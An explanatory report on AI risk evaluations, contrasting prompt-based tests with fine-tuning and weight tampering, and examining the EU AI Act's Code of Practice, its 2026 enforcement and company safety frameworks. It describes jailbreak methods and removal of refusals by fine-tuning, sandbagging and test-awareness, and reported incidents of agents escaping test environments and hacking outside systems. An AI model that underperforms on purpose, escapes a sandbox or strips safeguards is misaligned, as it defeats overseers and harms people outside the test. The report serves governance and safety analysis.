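# AI risk evaluations in governance frameworks, and the gap between prompt-based testing and realistic threats

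## What a risk evaluation shows, and for which kind of access

A risk evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a test used to judge how much harm the model could do, or help people do. Most of the models tested are large language models, which respond to written instructions (prompts) with text, computer code and sometimes actions on a computer. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. Since about 2023, the results have informed decisions about whether a company releases a model, what protections it adds and, in a few jurisdictions, whether it has met a legal duty.

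Most of these tests are input-output evaluations, in which an evaluator writes prompts and scores the model's answers without modifying the model. This matches the access of an ordinary customer, who can also only write prompts. It matches less well when the developer has published the model for download, because anyone can then modify the model before prompting it.

### What evaluators test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do in an area where skill is dangerous. In biology, the evaluator might ask the model several hundred multiple-choice questions about pathogens. In cyber offence, the evaluator might give it a program with a known flaw and see whether it can find and exploit the flaw.

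A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections against misuse hold. The evaluator starts with requests the model should refuse and looks for a wording that gets an answer anyway, known as a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are very simple. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research to which over 100 experts contributed, mention putting the request in the past tense or translating it into Swahili. They add that many leading models now resist most of the familiar jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones.

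A model-level safeguard is part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. If a model has been trained to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, that safeguard is present on any computer that runs the weights. A system-level safeguard is something the operator adds around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a monitor that flags suspicious accounts, and it works only where the operator runs it.

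Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into bringing out everything a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps. Because of this under-elicitation, anyone who had tested it earlier would have reported a lower score than users could later get from the same model.

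Finally, a test needs a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, with what skill, resources and access, and by what steps. One threat model might describe a person with no training in biology who pays for a chatbot subscription. Another might describe a funded group whose machine-learning engineer retrains an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama models). A reassuring result about the subscriber may have almost no bearing on the group.

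### How test results came to carry decisions

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, was an early blueprint for governance based on such tests. The researchers noted that developers do not choose a general-purpose model's capabilities one by one. Training produces harmful abilities along with useful ones, often to the developer's surprise, so someone has to look for them. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations and "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. The results would inform whether to continue a training run, whether and how to deploy the model, what to report to outsiders and how tightly to guard the weights.

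Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Extreme harm meant, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the rule can assume misuse, refusals during the test count for little until someone has shown that they hold up. The group also wanted evaluators to surface latent capabilities by prompt engineering or by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. So the idea of changing the model to test it was there early on. They also made clear that evaluation was necessary but not sufficient, and that too much faith in good results could itself lead to risky releases.

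A year later, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments along these lines. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits them to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The text prescribes no test method. Companies choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and take outside evaluations into account "as appropriate". Meta, which publishes weights, and Anthropic, which sells access to a model on servers, made the same promise. The text adds no duty to test what happens after someone retrains a downloaded model.

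Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of the frameworks rely on if-then commitments, under which the developer adds stronger security and monitoring if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Several developers also added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests, because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

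Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. This is partly because many benchmarks measure something other than what their makers claim. For example, a model can often find the right option on a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark can miss what matters in use, and no set of tests can anticipate every failure. In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

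Pre-deployment testing also became harder during 2025 because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. In red-teaming, evaluators play the attacker and adapt as they go. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or few resources.

### What an attacker can do at each level of access

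Developers release models on a scale that runs from fully private to fully open. For misuse, three points on it matter most.

**Prompting through an API.** An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the operator's servers. An attacker can reword a request hundreds of times, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over separate conversations. But every attempt goes through any filters the operator has installed, and the operator can log it, close the account, and repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

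**Fine-tuning through an API.** Some operators let customers upload training examples and then use a version of the model trained on them. The customer changes the model's weights without seeing them. This can be enough to break a safeguard. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The operator can still inspect the uploaded data and filter the model's answers, but a closed model with a fine-tuning service is exposed to a form of tampering that a prompt-only test doesn't cover.

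**Holding the weights.** Someone with a copy of the weights can switch off any filter that came with the model, fine-tune away its refusals, train in a harmful skill it lacked, or alter its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. No operator monitors these attempts or limits their number. The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are released. OpenAI recalled its GPT-4o update, but it could not have recalled the copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult.

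Bengio and colleagues point out that many people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to do any of this; the concern is the few who are highly motivated. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

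A little notation makes it clear what a test can establish for each kind of attacker. Call the model *M*, and suppose the evaluator gives each answer a harm score *h*, which is higher the more the answer would help an attacker. Let *T* be the set of prompts that the evaluator tried and *X* the set of all prompts that the model can accept. Let *A* be the set of models that a particular attacker could make out of *M* within a budget of money, skill and time. *A* includes *M* itself, because the attacker is free to change nothing. Now define three worst cases:

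- *t* = the highest *h*(*M*, *x*) for any *x* in *T* (the worst result among the tested prompts)
- *p* = the highest *h*(*M*, *x*) for any *x* in *X* (the worst result over all prompts)
- *w* = the highest *h*(*M′*, *x*) for any *x* in *X* and any *M′* in *A* (the worst result over all prompts and all the modified models that the attacker can afford to make)

It follows that

***t* ≤ *p* ≤ *w***

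Every tested prompt is also a possible prompt, so *t* cannot exceed *p*. The unmodified model is one of the attacker's options, so *p* cannot exceed *w*. Both inequalities hold for any model and any scoring rule, and proving them takes no experiment, but they don't show how far apart the three numbers are.

More testing can narrow the gap between *t* and *p*, but no evaluator can close it by trying every possible prompt. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of just 20 tokens, and Che and colleagues note that such strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe. One prompt that extracts a dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, but even ten thousand failed prompts cannot rule out that another would work.

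The gap between *p* and *w* depends on the model and on the attacker's budget. It may be small for a model that already answers everything it can. It is likely to be large if the model was trained to refuse requests it could otherwise answer, or if a modest amount of new training data would teach it a missing skill. Filters widen the gap further, because a test of a finished product with its filters running measures the model and filters together, while a person with the weights can run the model alone.

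To address this, the evaluator can tamper with the model too. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes the model in a few different ways, prompts each version, and records the worst result, *s*. This is also a lower bound on *w*, because the evaluator has tried only a few of the modifications open to the attacker. Poorly chosen training data or too short a training run gives a low *s* regardless of what the model can do.

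The inequality does not guarantee that *s* is higher than *p*, even though tampering is the stronger form of attack. In a hypothetical example, the tested prompts reach a harm score of 0.2, an undiscovered prompt would reach 0.5, a clumsy fine-tuning run reaches 0.4 and a competent one would reach 0.8. The evaluator reports 0.4 as the result "under tampering", which is less than the 0.5 a patient customer could reach by prompting alone.

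Che and colleagues found something similar when they measured how accurately Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions about hazardous biology. It scored 0.70 without any attack, 0.75 under the best of five prompt attacks and 0.71 under the best of six kinds of tampering. Nobody had tried to remove the knowledge from that model, so there was presumably little for tampering to recover. On models trained to suppress the knowledge, tampering usually recovered more than prompts did. Evaluators therefore need evidence for each model to tell whether a given set of tampering tests reveals more than prompts can. That evidence is always somewhat indirect, because an evaluator can show that *s* is higher than *t* but nobody can measure *p*.

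A test score is a proxy for harm. Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests can inflate it, and Bengio and colleagues observe that pre-deployment tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice. So *t* can be a lower bound on the worst score and still exaggerate the danger. Under-elicitation lowers the estimate and artificial tasks raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

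### What a low score can mean

Suppose a model answers 27% of a set of four-option virology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The simplest explanation is that the model lacks the knowledge, but the evaluator may also have required it to answer with only a letter, without working through the problem, or withheld a search tool that any real user would have. The model may also have declined most of the questions, with the scoring program counting each refusal as a wrong answer. Models have also performed worse in experimental evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging.

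An evaluator can partly tell these apart. Reading the answers will reveal open refusals. Repeating the test with more computing time, better tools and several attempts per question shows whether the first try was too weak. Testing a version of the model from before its safety training also helps. Shevlane and colleagues recommended evaluation throughout development partly because results from the end of the process are unlikely to reveal much about the underlying model. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing and run the questions again. If the score jumps after fine-tuning that taught no virology, the model already had the knowledge. If the score stays near 25%, low capability becomes more likely, though a better-resourced attacker might still find what the evaluator missed.

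The distinction matters because refusal and lack of knowledge protect against different people. Refusal is a real obstacle to someone who can only send prompts, as long as no jailbreak works. Someone with the weights can remove it, possibly with little effort. A true lack of knowledge hinders both, at least until someone with the weights trains the knowledge in.

### Marginal risk

Even if an evaluation is done well and the model scores high, anyone might be able to get the same help from a model released last year, or from a library. Some companies therefore state the risk they will accept in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If *E* is everything already available and *R*(*E*) is the associated risk, the marginal risk of releasing a model *M* is *R*(*E* with *M*) − *R*(*E*).

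This approach is appealing because it measures what the decision would change. Withholding a model prevents little harm if people can download an equally capable one for free, and it deprives researchers and small firms of the model.

The main weakness is that small increases compound. Each released model becomes part of *E*, so the next developer starts from a higher baseline. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by about 63%. Bengio and colleagues make this general point and add that the marginal risk of a single release is hard to estimate because it depends so much on context. The problem is worse with open weights, because nobody can remove a released model from the baseline.

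Poor elicitation can also distort marginal risk, which is the difference between two estimates, by skewing either one. An evaluator who works hard to elicit the older models' capabilities but tests the new one only lightly will find that the new one adds little. Each estimate has to reflect the kind of access the public has, or would have, to that model. If the older model is available only behind filters and account checks, its unfiltered score overstates what the public can already get from it, and so understates the added risk of releasing a comparable model with open weights.

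## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, the European Union's (EU) main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate them. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces this duty through its AI Office. The Act describes the duty only briefly, and most of the detail, including how hard an evaluator must try, is in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

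### From the statute to the test

The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", a category set out in Article 51. The category centres on risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

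The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that this threshold would remain suitable. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, they say they had assumed the duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to update it, consider measures of capability, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The presumption also does not depend on how a company releases its model, so it would miss a downloadable model trained with less computing power that might be easier to misuse than a closed model above the threshold.

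Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. Companies must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the start of enforcement.

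A company that releases the weights of a model that poses systemic risk has the same duty to evaluate it as a company that sells access to one. Article 53(2) exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that this exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

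The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office usually asks questions under Article 91 first, and can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers fall short. The second power lets officials check a company's results independently.

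### The steps from scenario to release

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company can comply with the Act without signing the Code, but if it signs, it commits to write its own safety framework and to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market.

Each signatory begins its assessment by identifying risks. It must consider four risks and look for others: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. These scenarios are threat models, but the drafters avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

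The chapter lists a model's release strategy and its "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of risk. A company that publishes weights would therefore find it hard to justify omitting a scenario in which someone downloads the model and removes its refusals. But the text calls only for "appropriate" scenarios and lets the company decide how many to include and how detailed they should be.

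The company, rather than a public body, also sets the acceptance criteria. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier might be the ability to talk a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. The company must justify its tiers and describe the protections it would need at each one.

Signatories then evaluate the model. They may use question sets, red-teaming or human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. They must include some open-ended testing to look for behaviour they did not anticipate. Quick automated tests are enough at checkpoints during development, but the full assessment must meet the stricter standards of Appendix 3. Signatories use all this information to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either by calculation or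 with a label such as "moderate".

When the company compares the result with its criteria, it must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation, later gains in capability, and the chance that someone circumvents or deactivates the safeguards. In the notation of the previous section, the margin allows for how far *p* or *w* might lie above *t* and *s*, the worst results that the evaluators found. The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and a company that doesn't know how far its tests fell short has little basis for deciding.

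Signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and repeat the assessment. Each company makes this decision itself, and the chapter does not require it to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

The AI Office receives a report from the company, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Even five outputs could show an official that a low score came from refusals, though they would be too few to estimate how often the model refused.

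### Appendix 3 and the effort it demands

Appendix 3 requires elicitation to reach "at least a state-of-the-art level". The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so copying what other companies usually do is not enough. Evaluators must use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. Suggested techniques include more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

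The most important requirement for this subject is that evaluators must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the expected use of the model, such as the tools the company plans to connect to it.

The Code requires evaluators to imitate a realistic attacker, but the attacker's strength depends on a scenario that the company writes. A company that considers only unskilled people typing into a chat window can meet the minimum with fairly light testing. The chapter is more specific about thieves. Its security rules describe outside hackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The chapter has no such profile for a person who fine-tunes a model to misuse it.

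Appendix 3 also calls for evaluators to have "adequate access" to the model, which can extend to its activations, its gradients (which show how a change to each weight would affect the result) and the raw scores behind each word it produces. Access can include the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without refusing. The qualifier "as appropriate" leaves open how much of this a given evaluation needs. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find the software bugs and refusals that can make a model look less capable than it is.

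The chapter treats fine-tuning as a threat as well as a testing method. Signatories must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and Appendix 3 repeats the phrase about adversarial pressure, including the fine-tuning example, in its requirement to test those safeguards.

It is less clear that a fine-tuning test is compulsory. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a requirement covers, so the testing clause makes adversarial pressure compulsory. But fine-tuning appears only as an example, after "e.g.", and a signatory could argue that jailbreaks alone supply the pressure. That argument seems fair for a model that stays on the company's servers, but it is weak for a model with public weights, because the robustness clause requires signatories to take account of "the model's release and distribution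 strategy".

How thoroughly a company must test its safeguards also depends on how much it relies on them. A company that considers its model too weak to be dangerous can test the model's refusals lightly, but its case then depends almost entirely on good elicitation.

### One model, released in two ways

In an example with invented figures, a company defines a tier at a score of 60% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks. The new model scores 15% with its ordinary refusals, 30% with the best jailbreak, and 45% in its helpful-only version. After evaluators fine-tune the model on biology papers and connect a search tool, it scores 65%.

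If the company offers the model only through an API, with no fine-tuning service, the misuse actor in its scenario is a customer who can write prompts and build software around the model. To match that customer's abilities, evaluators need good jailbreaks and tools, but they do not obviously need fine-tuning. The company might therefore report 45% as the model's capability and 30% as what a determined customer could achieve, and place the model below the tier.

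If the company publishes the weights, a relevant misuse actor can fine-tune the model. To match that actor, evaluators must fine-tune it too, and the model then scores 65% and reaches the tier. OpenAI ran tests like this on its gpt-oss models before releasing them.

The text states only the duty to match relevant misuse actors. Taking this to mean jailbreaks for the API and fine-tuning for open weights is an inference, though the clause leaves little alternative for open weights. The duty can be read more strictly for the API, because the matching clause is a minimum and the glossary describes elicitation as a way to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". On that reading, the company should fine-tune the model in both cases, and the model reaches the tier in both. The API release would still be easier to defend because the company could point to its filters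 and account monitoring.

The same contrast runs through other parts of the chapter. In this table, only the left-hand column reports the text.

| What signatories must do | Likely meaning for an API | Likely meaning for public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Match the expected use context | Test with the tools the company offers | Test with tools that others are likely to connect |
| Test safeguards under adversarial pressure | Attack refusals and filters together, with jailbreaks | Attack refusals alone, with fine-tuning as well as jailbreaks |
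| Monitor the model after release | Study usage logs | Watch public forums, software repositories and known malware |
| Withdraw or recall the model if necessary | Switch off access | Stop distributing it, while existing copies remain in use |

The last row matters for the safety margin. A company that finds it has under-elicited a model can correct the mistake if the model is behind an API, but not once the weights are public, so it has reason to leave a wider margin before publishing them. The chapter does not state this reasoning, but it lists a related protection, staged access to a model, which can mean not publishing the weights at first.

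### Outside evaluators and the "similarly safe" exemption

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model before release. These evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the signatory, and they should get the same kind of access, time and resources as the signatory's own teams.

A company may forgo independent external evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

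A reference model is one that has already completed the full assessment or that was on the market before the chapter appeared. The company must know it well, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions in Appendix 2:

- The company foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
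- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The exemption also means that, after release, the company need not give outside evaluators free access to the model or publish a summary of its report. It still has to carry out its own assessment.

The exemption is sensible, since a slightly smaller version of a well-studied model rarely needs a new outside investigation. But light-weight benchmarks are the tests most likely to miss what a determined attacker could get from a model. For example, a company that has sold a model through an API for a year may want to publish its weights. The model and its scores would be unchanged, so on benchmarks alone it would be exempt, even though attackers could then fine-tune it. The conditions on scenarios and safeguards should prevent this, but the company itself applies them.

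Small increases could also accumulate, as they can under marginal-risk reasoning, because a model that qualifies this year and completes its own assessment can serve as the reference for next year's model. The chapter explicitly uses a marginal-risk argument in its security rules, which do not require a model to be protected against theft if it is less capable than some model that anyone can already download.

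### Who signed, and the problem of verification

Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55, and signing does not guarantee compliance.

Much of the criticism concerns trust. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three advocacy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power.

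The Commission would presumably answer that Article 92 already allows it to test models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But the legal power to test models is of little use without people who can run state-of-the-art evaluations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter. The report found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had made a similar complaint in 2025.

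Another objection, this one political, comes from President Donald Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that, on paper, the law covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Arab48 reports that the Commission has questioned Chinese companies too.

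### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports that the office asked the 30-odd companies about safety and security, so it is unclear how many had to account for their evaluations.

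Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Act requires outside testing of very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement is firmer than the Code, which allows two exceptions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that she also told them all the companies had by then answered the August questions.

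Accidents during testing raised further questions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes Anthropic's incidents to a configuration error that connected a supposedly simulated environment to the real internet. These cases show a risk of strong elicitation. A realistic test of cyber offence gives a capable model tools and a lot of freedom, so a mistake in the set-up can harm people outside the test.

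Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November the Office also asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. Under the Code, signatories must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

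Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's unnamed sources argue instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

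The official's position is awkward for a law meant to prevent harm, because the rules would cover a dangerous test only after something had gone wrong. The Code goes further by committing its signatories, who include both companies, to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. But the Code is voluntary, and breaking a commitment under it does not automatically breach the Act.

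In December 2026, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

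## How AI companies' safety frameworks use evaluations

The European Code commits each signatory to write a safety framework, but the largest developers had begun writing their own before the Code existed. A framework lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out what the company will do once a model has them. The company chooses the capabilities, runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

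*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve safety frameworks. They include those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, three of which have since changed theirs. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose a severe risk and so calls for new protections.

The second and current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025 and may soon be replaced. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic updates its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) more often, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Meta now calls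 its framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and used an updated version to test Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026.

| Company | Threshold | Evidence that a model has reached it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability levels in three tracked categories | Internal evaluations and expert assessment | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Evidence and arguments in a Risk Report, with no fixed tests | Planned protections, and a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations |
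| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, plus tracked capability levels in some domains | Early-warning evaluations and a wider assessment | An explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Meta | Deployment thresholds | Tests before and after the company adds safeguards | A decision on deployment |

### From a test result to a decision

Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations as part of a fuller analysis of a model's capabilities, then explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, a designated internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company releases a model broadly.

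OpenAI acted on the possibility that its model Astra had crossed a capability threshold before it had firm evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Later that month, The Free Press Journal reports, many research workloads related to Astra were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

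That evidence came within a month, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. "Critical" here means that, with the right tools and access, a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by preparing stronger safeguards for the release rather than withholding the model altogether.

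Anthropic's policy describes its thresholds in more detail:

- **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapons in question could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more.
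- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** AI systems fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now Anthropic tests this only for research on AI itself.

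Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff collect evidence, including capability evaluations, and present their conclusions in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's safety framework, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

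Anthropic's policy sets out two kinds of consequences for crossing a threshold: measures the company promises to take regardless of what its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry. For non-novel weapons, the company plans to keep or improve its existing protections. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using a product or by stealing a model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it.

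The novel-weapons threshold also guards against a weakness of marginal-risk reasoning, which is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Anthropic compares the team using its model with a team in a world that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. With the baseline fixed in 2023, small increases since then would still add up to a large one.

### How hard the evaluators must try

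Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set numerical requirements, including using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a capability threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced both numbers with general requirements that evaluators match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would improve the model. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science was not mature enough to predict the right buffer.

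Version 3.4 is even less strict. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but the policy does not require evaluators to remove the model's refusals, connect it to tools or fine-tune it, though the company may well do all of these in practice. For models it sells in Europe, Anthropic has also signed the Code, whose Appendix 3 requires evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of relevant attackers. So the voluntary policy, which is supposed to reflect the company's own view of catastrophic risk, now gives evaluators less exact instructions than the Code does.

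Anthropic's 2024 review of its evaluations suggests why exact instructions are useful. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But it could identify the missing buffer as a breach only because the policy had specified one. A failure to meet a general duty to make a significant effort would be much harder to spot.

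The buffer was also meant to ensure that a model would be tested again before it reached the threshold. Suppose a company retests its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which accounts for both more computing and better algorithms. If a model that passes would need a sixfold increase to reach the threshold, the next test will happen before it gets there. Without a known buffer, a model could narrowly pass one test and cross the threshold before the next. The calculation covers only improvements by the developer, not those made by a customer who connects the model to a new tool or a stranger who downloads it and trains it further.

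OpenAI's definition of "Critical" assumes an attacker with "the right tools and access". A test in which Astra only answered questions about security flaws therefore could not show that the model was below the threshold. The test would need to give Astra realistic tools, time and targets.

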